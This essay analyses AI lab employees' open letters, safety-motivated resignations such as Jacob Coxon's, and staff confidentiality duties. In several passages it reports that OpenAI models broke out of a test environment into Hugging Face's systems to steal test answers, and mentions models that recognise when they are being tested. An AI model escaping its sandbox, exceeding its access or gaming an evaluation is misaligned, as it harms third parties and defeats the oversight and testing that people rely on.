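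Under the last principle, a company would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signers accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wanted them to be free to go public until then. This was the boldest request in any of the three letters, because a company that agreed to it would have to tolerate some leaks.

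The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the 2024 letter. Their names appear under a separate heading, so readers can distinguish them from the insiders who signed it. In September 2024, Saunders attached the full letter to his testimony to a Senate committee (Saunders, 2024).

The February letter grew out of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The signers wrote that officials were now trying to get Google and OpenAI to accept what Anthropic had refused. They based this claim on an Axios report of 23 February, so they disclosed nothing confidential.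 They did not ask for a complete break with the military.

The signers reasoned that if managers at Google or OpenAI expected the other company to give in, holding out would look like losing a contract for nothing. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Employees can't bind their companies, but hundreds of signatures from both made it less likely that either could concede quietly without opposition. The letter was therefore for staff at both companies as much as for the managers it addressed.

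More than 100 Google employees who work on AI also wrote directly to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking for the same limits, The Decoder reported, citing the New York Times. In April hundreds of Google's AI researchers wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to keep the company's systems out of classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quoted from a copy that someone had shared with the news organization, which in practice made it an open letter.

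In the three-paragraph July letter, the signers wrote that the leading labs believe they may be close to automating AI research, in which AI systems would design and train their successors. They argued that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Society may need the option to slow development, they wrote, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

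Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, called the wording of the July letter "notably careful and slightly vague". The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now. They also did not mention a recent incident that was on many people's minds. OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

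The July wording was also vaguer than that of 2024. The 2024 signers wrote that loss of control over AI systems could result in human extinction, and the July text contains no such statement. Three people signed both: Neel Nanda, who was at Google DeepMind both times, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI by 2024 and worked at Anthropic in 2026.

### What 4% of staff can show

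On the evening of 28 July, Andrew Trask posted an estimate of the share of each company's employees who had signed the letter. He counted signers by searching the letter's website for each company's name, and took employee numbers from LinkedIn the same day.

- Anthropic: 546 ÷ 5,567 = 9.8%
- OpenAI: 350 ÷ 10,473 = 3.3%
- Google and DeepMind: 199 ÷ 10,219 = 1.9%
- All three: 1,095 ÷ 26,259 = 4.2%

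The last figure is below 5.0%, the average of the three percentages above it, because OpenAI and Google have lower shares than Anthropic and each has nearly twice as many employees in this count.

The signature counts are good enough. A text search can match a company's name in a comment as well as in the list of signers, but akrolsmir's slightly earlier counts of 533, 330 and 191 signers from the same three companies give 4.0%.

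The employee counts are much less reliable because they come from LinkedIn, which counts people whose profiles name a company as their employer. This misses staff without a profile and includes former staff who have not updated theirs. If OpenAI had 7,000 employees, for example, the share who signed would be 5% instead of 3.3%.

Google's 1.9% is less reliable because the signers and the employees counted seem to come from different groups. The letter's website labelled the 199 signers only as "Google", and they included a security chief who deals with Google Cloud's media clients. The 10,219 employees seem to be DeepMind's alone, since Lee reported that Google as a whole had about 187,000 in mid-2025. Using that total gives 0.1%. The true share of the people who build Google's frontier models could be higher or lower than 1.9%, depending on how many of the 199 work on them.

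Even with exact headcounts, the share of employees who signed would not measure staff opinion. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior staff, and noted that far more than 4% of the biggest names had signed. Some of the other 96% probably never saw the letter before it came out. Others may have disagreed with it, found it too weak, or agreed but preferred to keep quiet. The 4% is a rough minimum for the share of staff willing to sign this text, not an estimate of how many agree with it. At Anthropic, the share who signed could even exceed the share who sincerely agree, since some people will sign what the chief executive has signed.

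The February letter is another reason to be cautious about inferring staff opinion from signatures. On 2 March it had 691 Google signers, more than three times as many as the July letter had on its first day. OpenAI had 96 signers on the February letter and 350 on the July letter. Google's employees have organised against military contracts since 2018, and several of OpenAI's leaders signed in July. Either fact could account for much of the difference, so the counts are weak evidence that Google's staff care more about weapons and OpenAI's more about runaway research. Finding out what staff think would require putting the same questions to a random sample and keeping the answers confidential.

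The list also includes people who aren't researchers, such as recruiters, account executives and a content producer at Meta. A few signatories work at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Mistral. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, is listed as a consultant to Anthropic. Mowshowitz found Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously absent.

### Strong texts and long lists

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees. Four hundred of them think the government should prepare for a possible slowdown, 100 of those want a slowdown now, and 20 of those want a permanent ban. A letter calling for a permanent ban could get 20 signatures, and readers would know that every signer wants one. A letter calling only for preparation could get all 400, but readers couldn't tell whether 20 of the signers want a ban or 390 do.

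Executives have more reasons than engineers to insist on weak wording. Readers will take a chief scientist's signature as a sign of company policy, and investors and regulators may ask about it. Some of the reasons are legal. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed in July, pointed out that coordinating a slowdown with rivals may conflict with antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. Asking the government to prepare for something avoids most of these difficulties.

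Whom a letter addresses also seems to affect who will sign it openly. In 2024, the signers asked companies to give up legal tools they could use against their own staff, and no senior executive signed. In February, the signers asked managers to keep turning down a powerful customer, and about half signed anonymously. In July, the signers asked nothing of their employers, and some of the employers signed too. Three letters are too few to establish a pattern, particularly as events in the summer of 2026 had alarmed many people who might not have signed anything two years earlier. Still, executives can much more easily ask Washington for help than sign demands addressed to themselves.

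The July organisers partly solved the problem by letting signers add comments. akrolsmir copied all 70 that were public on the first day. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his comment "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" and said he was deeply wary of how governments might use AI. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Lauren Deason of Meta wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant.

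Other signers of the three-paragraph letter went far beyond its text in their comments. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, wrote that the industry is trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them, and called this "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Only about 6% of signers commented, so the comments show the range of opinions but not how common each one was.

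Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns that AI could wipe out humanity, went through the text clause by clause and concluded that its signers were "softpedaling". He objected to the opening, where they wrote that AI could create a dramatically better future but that this outcome "is not guaranteed". In his view, experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would be impressed by a joint statement that better commutes were not guaranteed.

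The signers wrote that society may need time to "address emerging risks". Soares also suspected that the public would take this to mean recent trouble, such as models that break out of tests, while many signers had in mind machines that replace humanity. He doubted that the "security measures" and "oversight" mentioned in the same sentence of the letter would help against AI that was rapidly improving itself, and thought that mentioning them made the problem look manageable. He suggested that the signers should have asked for the option to *stop* before automated research ran out of control. They had already written "may need", so the stronger verb would not have committed them to stopping.

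Soares praised the letter's plain statement that automated research might outrun human control, and he assumed that company communications teams had fought over the wording.

Mowshowitz agreed with Soares about the danger but defended the text. He wrote that the phrase about emerging risks was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and he thought that was the right choice. The organisers had asked for preparation, written "pace" where others had written "pause", and left out the worst outcomes, so that people could sign without agreeing on how bad things were. He thought the text contained about as much as it could while still attracting that many signers, and that "stop" would have lost many of them. Security and oversight were, in his view, worth mentioning because they were necessary, even if they were not enough. He read the opening words of the request, about building on work already under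 way, as a pitch to a White House that had begun to review new models. But he conceded that the first sentence was too soft.

The comments support Mowshowitz on the word "stop". Hadfield and Sawyer would probably have rejected the word. Vie McCoy of OpenAI, who was proud to have signed, wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". It is less clear that the signers had to avoid mentioning extinction. In May 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a one-sentence statement that named extinction as a risk of AI. That statement contained no request to any government, though, and executives may be willing to describe a terrible danger or ask for a policy but reluctant to do both in one document.

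Soares is right about the drawback of the letter's ambiguity. A legislator can fairly tell a hearing that more than a thousand lab employees want the government to prepare tools for slowing AI down, but not that they fear for humanity's survival. Many of them may, but the organisers chose wording that people without that fear could also sign.

### Staff dissent or company lobbying

A message counts as lobbying if the company authorised it, and as an informal channel otherwise. The first two letters were clearly informal, because their signers were pressing their own employers. It is harder to tell whether the July letter was authorised.

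Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed the petition on the first day. Anthropic then said, "We support this petition, signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff." OpenAI also published a statement of support and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic employees who signed in July were asking for something the company already wanted. On 4 June it had become the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

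OpenAI may have helped write the letter. "We helped participate in the language on that," Altman told reporters in Washington on 29 July, in a remark to Bloomberg quoted in SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*. Axios reported the next day that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, but three days later Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that "OpenAI researchers" had. Altman's "we" could mean that the company's policy staff edited the draft on its behalf, which would make OpenAI a co-author, or that a few researchers sent the organisers suggestions, as any signer might, in which case it was still a staff letter.

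The second Axios article also discussed the letter alongside several openly corporate documents. Four days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting open models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies signed that letter in their own names rather than on behalf of their staff.

Some critics see the labs' calls for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which large companies seek rules that shut out rivals and open models. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder, replied that there was too much evidence that the signers were sincerely uneasy about where their models were heading. Both views could be true of different signers. The letter contains no rule that anyone could check for favouritism, so the charge is hard to prove or refute. The signers said that competition keeps any one company from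 slowing down alone, which may well be correct but also gives their employers an excuse to carry on.

In his comment, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, called for labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, "even before the USG [US government] gets involved". This might have been a more awkward request to include in the letter's main text, because the signatories would have been asking something of every employer on the list.

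There is also good evidence that many people signed for themselves. Two non-profits organised the letter, and Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed it as companies only after it had gone live. This timing is stronger evidence for OpenAI than for Anthropic, whose staff could see their chief executive's signature on the first day. Stephanie Chan of Google wrote that she had signed in a personal capacity. Her colleague Swante Scholz criticised his employer, writing "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". akrolsmir also counted 62 signers at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article the same day arguing that the safest course was to give powerful AI to as many people as possible.

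The letter therefore has to be classified signer by signer. For Anthropic's employees, it was authorised advocacy. For employees of Google and Meta, which Notebookcheck did not list as backers, it was a fully informal channel. OpenAI's signers fall somewhere between, rather like the officials in Pozen's study whose bosses tolerate a disclosure they did not order. Scholz's comment was dissent, but the letter as a whole was not, because its signers asked their employers for nothing.

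When a company backs a staff letter, the letter becomes better evidence that the company would cooperate if the government acted, but poorer evidence about disagreements inside the company. In this case, the backing concealed at least one disagreement. Jacob Coxon signed the same text as his chief executive in July and publicly resigned from Anthropic in September.

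## Resignations with a public statement

An employee risks very little by signing an open letter that the chief executive has also signed. Resigning is a much greater sacrifice, so many readers are more willing to trust a warning from someone who has resigned. This trust is partly justified, because few people would give up so much for a claim they thought was false. But sincere people can be mistaken, and some who resign lose less than they appear to.

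### What counts as a public departure

Most exits from frontier labs do not count as public departures, because the person either did not choose to leave or raised no public concern about the employer or the industry.

In February 2026 two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, announced within about a day of each other that they were leaving, which meant that half of the company's twelve founders had left. Neither man complained about anything; Wu wrote fondly of his colleagues, and Ba thanked Elon Musk. Ba also predicted that AI systems would probably start improving themselves within twelve months. He sounded excited about this, but Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September over much the same prospect, which he described as a danger.

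Musk then said that a reorganisation had required xAI to part with some people, so it isn't clear that everyone who left that month chose to. This matters because a dismissed employee has not chosen to give anything up in order to speak and may hold a grudge, though the warning could still be correct.

A resignation over safety counts as a public departure only if the person voices the concern publicly. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, among those who left labs over safety. But when Sutskever resigned in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Jan Leike, who had run a safety team with Sutskever and resigned the same week, openly criticised the company, so his resignation does count.

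People who move to a rival lab can also make their departure public, though most leave without criticizing their old employer. According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously. Few people outside the two companies heard his opinion of OpenAI until he quit Anthropic. Leike also joined Anthropic, about two weeks after he left OpenAI, so his criticism of OpenAI may have helped Anthropic, whether or not he intended it to.

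### Leike, Sharma, Hitzig and Coxon

Leike had co-led the OpenAI team assigned to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's safeguards research team until 9 February 2026, when he resigned and published the letter he had sent to his colleagues. According to Global News, he wrote that the "world is in peril", not just from AI but from a "whole series of interconnected crises". He said he had achieved what he had hoped to at Anthropic, but had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He planned to study poetry. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation* mocked the letter as "extreme vagueposting".

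Two days later, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had just left OpenAI, objected in a New York Times essay to the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote that people tell chatbots about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and that advertising built on that record could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. She also suggested other ways to pay for the service.

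| | Role | Concern | How specific? | What leaving cost | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Co-leader of a safety team | Products were taking priority over safety | Fairly: he said his team was short of computing power | A senior post, though he soon had another at Anthropic | Posts on X |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research | Several global crises, and the difficulty of acting on one's values | Hardly at all | A senior post, and perhaps a career in AI | Letter to colleagues, posted on X |
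| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | Researcher | Advertising could exploit what users confide | Very: she criticised one product decision | Her job | New York Times essay |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher | A race to build AI that improves itself | Little about either company's conduct, more about remedies | His job and all his Anthropic shares, though he kept his OpenAI shares | Posts on X, after an exclusive for the Wall Street Journal |

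Hitzig's complaint was the easiest to check, because anyone who uses ChatGPT can see whether it shows advertisements. OpenAI's managers could have confirmed or denied Leike's claim about computing power. Sharma's letter contained little that anyone could check, because he feared something that hadn't happened yet.

The medium also affects what readers learn. A newspaper essay gives the writer room for an argument and an editor to question it, which suited Hitzig's subject. David Robinson also wrote an essay, for The Atlantic, when he left OpenAI in October 2026. A post on X is shorter and less careful, but the writer's colleagues can answer it in public within the hour, as Coxon's did.

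### Jacob Coxon's resignation

News reports give different dates for Coxon's post. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) gives Monday, the Associated Press gives Tuesday 8 September, and other accounts give the 9th. The number at the end of an X post's address encodes the time it was posted. Coxon's corresponds to 00:04 on 9 September in Coordinated Universal Time, which was 5:04 pm on the 8th in California. The 8th and 9th are therefore both correct, depending on the time zone, and Monday is wrong.

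He was 27. He had joined OpenAI in 2023, worked on GPT-4o among other projects, and then spent about four months at Anthropic. At both companies he researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of text. One headline incorrectly gave him three years at Anthropic, and ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) incorrectly described him as a former safety researcher.

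Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". According to him, many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it very well but raced anyway because they believed no one else would act responsibly. He thought a decision of this size "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal messaging service).

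Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no proof and did not say what anyone should do. The second complaint is a little unfair. In the thread, Coxon said that agreements between American labs to slow down had become more viable since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and that stopping a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He also asked other lab researchers to call for different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work. But Forlini is right that he described no incident, memo or decision that a regulator could investigate. Ian Krietzberg, who had earlier criticized the Gladstone report in detail, told her that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, since he revealed nothing private about their practices.

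In interviews, Coxon was milder about Anthropic than he had been on X. He told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also told WIRED that Anthropic was the most responsible of the companies (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). This seems inconsistent with his statement that "neither company is acting responsibly". He probably meant that entering the race is irresponsible however carefully a company runs it. That is a serious argument, but outsiders can judge it for themselves, and his time at Anthropic gives him little extra authority on it.

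Coxon has more authority on what his colleagues believe, and three of them supported him in public while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied to Coxon's post about 80 minutes later. He wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he also stressed the low risk from current models. He feared superintelligence that comes out of automated AI research.

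Samuel Marks, who leads a team that researches ways to oversee AI, posted his own account about five hours after Hubinger and said that he was not speaking for Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue because of commercial incentives and fear of less responsible rivals. He said the plan, insofar as one exists, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment that they can align their successors better than people can align today's systems. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Lichtenberg.

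These replies are good evidence for Coxon's claim about beliefs, at least among Anthropic's safety researchers, though they don't match it exactly. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, roughly 2030, while Hubinger's ten years run to 2036. Replies from three people on safety teams also don't show what the company's sales staff or engineers believe. Coxon told ABC News his impression was that people throughout the company talked about the big risks perhaps a couple of times a week.

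*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. An Anthropic spokesperson later said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks". They pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen safeguards. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* lists a change that weakened that policy in February, when Anthropic abandoned a commitment to act alone. The spokesperson also said that the industry should find "a lawful, verifiable way" to pace the release of powerful models together.

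None of these statements contradicted Coxon's factual claims. The company could hardly deny that its staff feared extinction, because its head of alignment science had just said so. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that called for a slowdown across the industry. Coxon told ABC News that it was "great".

### What giving up money shows

Economists call an action like Coxon's a costly signal. The standard example is Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find the degree too much trouble to be worth getting. The equivalent argument about resignations has four steps:

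1. Leaving costs the speaker money and position.
2. Someone who did not believe the warning would not pay that price.
3. The speaker therefore believes the warning.
4. The public should therefore believe it too.

Forlini accepted part of this argument. She wrote that Coxon's lost shares showed he was "putting his money where his mouth is".

Leaving did cost Coxon money. Anthropic employees come to own their shares only after six months, and he left two months too early to get any. According to Nolan, the company was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, so even a small holding might have been worth a great deal. But he kept his shares in OpenAI, which was planning its own listing at more than $1 trillion. Axios noted that earlier leavers, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably owned their shares by the time they resigned.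 Leike lost a senior post but had a comparable one within weeks.

Counting the whole salary as a sacrifice made for the warning is also a problem, because a researcher who has already decided to leave will lose her pay and unvested shares whether she publishes anything or not. Those losses show that she wanted to leave, but not that her public explanation is true. Speaking out carries additional risks, such as losing friends, making future employers wary and, under some contracts, losing shares she has already earned. Coxon's case is better evidence of sincerity than most, because someone who cared only about money could have waited until November, collected the first shares and then posted the same thread.

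Whether an insincere person would resign depends on what they would gain from it. Let C be what a person loses by leaving, G their personal gain from fame or a better job, and V the value they place on getting the warning out. A sincere person leaves if G + V is greater than C. An insincere person doesn't care about the warning, so V is zero and they leave only if G is greater than C. A resignation therefore distinguishes sincere people from insincere ones only when C is between G and G + V.

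Suppose an employee gives up $1 million by resigning and gains publicity worth $200,000. A sincere employee, who also values giving the warning at $2 million, would resign, but an insincere one would not. If the publicity were worth $1.5 million, both would resign, and observers could not tell from the resignation who was sincere.

Publicity can benefit the person who resigns. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* noted that Coxon had a Wikipedia article the day after he posted, and that he would have more career choices than a week earlier. He told WIRED that he might write independent commentary or work for an auditing or transparency body. He also told ABC News that he hadn't been hoping for a big response. That seems inconsistent with giving the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, though he could have hoped for a newspaper story without expecting to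 reach 100 million people.

The argument depends on the reward a leaver could have expected beforehand, which was modest in September 2026. Sharma's letter had attracted a small fraction of the attention Coxon later received, and Sharma was leaving to study poetry. People who resign after Coxon have seen that a warning can make an unknown researcher famous overnight. This may affect their decision, so their resignations will be weaker evidence of sincerity than his was.

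People also make large sacrifices for reasons other than belief. A bitter employee, for example, may give up a bonus to embarrass a manager. Coxon showed no sign of this, and he defended his former colleagues' motives even while condemning what they were doing. Overall, he very probably meant what he said.

A researcher who gives up money to resign is not necessarily right about the danger. A resignation is evidence of danger only if researchers are more likely to resign when the danger is real than when it isn't. For example, a reader might give a warning a 10% chance of being correct, and think a worried researcher would have a 30% chance of resigning if the danger were real and a 20% chance if it were not. The resignation should then raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 14%. If the researcher was equally likely to resign in both cases, the estimate should stay at 10%, however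 much money the researcher gave up.

The gap between 30% and 20% has to come from something the researcher has seen and other people have not. Leike had seen something like this, since he knew how much computing power his team received. Much of what alarmed Coxon was already public, including the attack on Hugging Face and models that recognise when someone is testing them. Hubinger's estimate is close to what researchers outside the labs were saying years earlier. In a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, which Nolan cited, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. The survey set no time limit, so Hubinger's 10% within a decade is more alarming, but it doesn't appear to be based on private information.

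Experts who have seen the same public evidence also disagree with Coxon, and the amount of money each side gave up doesn't show who is right. Gary Marcus told Business Insider that he took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

### The charge that it is all marketing

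Some critics think that warnings of extinction help to sell AI. Saying that a product might destroy humanity implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and both companies were about to ask investors for money. Huamani mentions sceptics who see such talk as a way to make the products seem "all-powerful". Ed Zitron wrote in his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At, that Anthropic had used the "mythology" around its Mythos model to scare people and to help raise money at a valuation of $965 billion.

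Coxon anticipated the charge of marketing and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted this remark in full. He later told Axios he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

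Coxon's point about executives is the stronger of the two, if it is true. Executives who exaggerated the danger for effect would sound more frightened in public than in private, and he describes the opposite. Marks says that fear increases with seniority, which also makes it less likely that top managers are promoting a danger they don't believe in. Outsiders can't hear the private conversations, so they have to rely on both men's accounts. Coxon's point about shares is weaker because he has a holding in OpenAI. If frightening people does raise the value of AI companies, he still stands to profit, although accusing OpenAI of understanding the stakes less well than Anthropic did, as he has, would be an odd way to raise the value of that holding.

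The resignation was also poor publicity for a share sale, since it involved a head of research warning, three weeks before the prospectus, that the company's product may kill its customers. David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, responded by demanding that Anthropic's offering wait until the claims had been investigated. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* pointed out that the company would soon have to describe such risks to the US financial regulator.

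David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that it is "demonstrably false" that warnings about AI are marketing, because people in the field had these worries decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. According to the openparliament.ca transcript, he conceded that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but he thought most of them were frightened and wanted somebody to step in and defuse the race. Companies could still exploit worries that old, but they are unlikely to have invented them.

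The computer scientist Cal Newport offers a different explanation in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He doesn't believe that programs built around language models can become superintelligent on their own, but he thinks the people at Anthropic mean what they say. In his view, the trouble comes from one narrow kind of system, an agent that works unsupervised for days with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks the labs could stop developing such agents and lose almost no revenue, and he guesses they continue because many of their people believe superintelligence will either save the world or end it. He may well underestimate how much customers want agents that work for days without help. But his explanation fits a man who walks away from his shares much better than the marketing theory does, and it allows that Coxon and his colleagues may be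 sincere and wrong.

The accusation that warnings about AI are marketing is much stronger against a company than against someone who has left it. Anthropic chooses when to publish a frightening report about its own model, and it benefits if a bank then buys that model to defend itself. A former employee's warning can also benefit the company, even if the company never wanted it. Investors who conclude from Coxon's thread that Anthropic is close to superintelligence may bid more for its shares, whatever he intended.

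### Leaving or staying

Resigning freed Coxon to say what he liked, within whatever limits his contracts set. In the week after he resigned, he spoke to Axios, WIRED, Time and ABC News, called his former employers irresponsible, and praised Amodei when he agreed with him. Current employees tend to be more careful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic to help write the principles that guide its models, published a long essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, about his decision to join, including his views on safety-minded people who work at labs. He says that he spoke only for himself but showed the text to the company's communications staff first. They may not have changed anything, but people who know their employer will read a draft probably write it slightly differently.

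A former employee's knowledge also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Coxon had already left the company by then, and within two weeks he had left Anthropic too. He can describe how both labs worked up to the summer of 2026, but not what they find in their next models. He could regain some access by joining a third-party evaluator, which is close to one of the careers he mentioned.

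How much influence someone loses by resigning depends on their job. After four months in pretraining, Coxon probably had little say over Anthropic's safety decisions, so he lost little by leaving. His work also helped to make models more capable, which was what worried him. Leike and Sharma led safety teams, so each left a vacancy that their employer could fill with someone less worried. Hirschman raised this problem in his 1970 book, arguing that the members who care most about quality are often the first to leave and that the organization then loses its best critics.

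The usual argument for staying is that somebody will build the technology anyway, so it had better be careful people. Marks says he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. Coxon thinks this reasoning keeps the race going, since every lab can use it to justify continuing. Each has a point, and which of them is right depends on quantities nobody knows, such as how much one more safety researcher or one more public resignation reduces the danger. But if Anthropic is the most responsible lab, people who leave it for Coxon's reasons weaken the company he trusts most, unless public pressure slows its rivals as well.

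Hubinger showed that staff can speak publicly without resigning. His post contained a probability and an admission about Anthropic's plans, both more precise than anything in Coxon's thread, and he is responsible for the research he was describing. He could do this because Anthropic tolerates it, and he included a kind word for the company. Readers can't tell what else he would have written as a former employee, and they might not have noticed his post if Coxon hadn't resigned that afternoon.

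An employee can make the sacrifice of resigning only once. If Hubinger keeps his job, he can revise his estimate next year after seeing the next models, while Coxon, having resigned, will have to learn about them from other people.

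## Confidentiality: what staff may disclose, in law and in ethics

If Jacob Coxon had left OpenAI in early 2024, the company would have asked him to sign an agreement not to disparage it, and warned him that he could lose shares he had already earned if he refused. OpenAI dropped that condition in May 2024. But lab staff still owe their employers other duties of secrecy, most of which continue after they leave, and US law lifts those duties only for disclosures to certain recipients.

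### Contracts, shares and trade secrets

New employees normally sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, in which they promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even when the criticism rests on true, public facts. A former engineer who repeats a newspaper report about the company doesn't break a confidentiality agreement, but she may well break a non-disparagement clause if she adds that the report shows the company is reckless. Some of these clauses are mutual, so the company also promises not to disparage the employee.

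Labs also pay their staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in stages. OpenAI once had the same six-month wait for new staff as Anthropic, but reportedly told employees in December 2025 that it would end it (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Without the wait, new staff lose less money by resigning early. Vested shares can still keep people cautious, because staff of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. Fortune (2026) quoted Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, who was "sort of stressing" about vested shares he could not yet sell, which made up a "huge proportion" of his wealth. Someone in his position has an obvious reason not to annoy the company, though he wasn't talking about criticising it.

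Trade-secret law applies even to someone who signed nothing when they left. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The owner can sue a person who reveals it in breach of a duty of secrecy.

Contracts can cover far more than that. In exit paperwork that former employees later leaked, OpenAI (2024) counted "staffing, practices, contract provisions and philosophies" as proprietary information, along with computer programs and trade secrets. OpenAI's philosophies seem unlikely to help a rival build anything.

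### Who would be harmed

William Saunders distinguished trade secrets from the much larger category of confidential information. Someone deciding whether to speak also needs to know who would suffer if the information got out.

| Information | Who is harmed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial secrets | The company and its investors | A training method, the price a large customer pays |
| Security-sensitive details | The public | A way around a model's safeguards, a flaw that would let thieves copy the model |
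| Private data | Users and colleagues | Chat logs, a complaint about a manager |
| Embarrassing facts | The company's reputation | A safety test that managers cut short, a promise they broke |

Someone who publishes security-sensitive details may harm the people she wants to protect, and she can't take the details back. Companies have their weakest case for secrecy when the facts are embarrassing, but they still have some reason to keep them private. Staff who expect every memo to reach a newspaper will write fewer memos, and a safety team needs to be able to raise half-formed worries without seeing them published.

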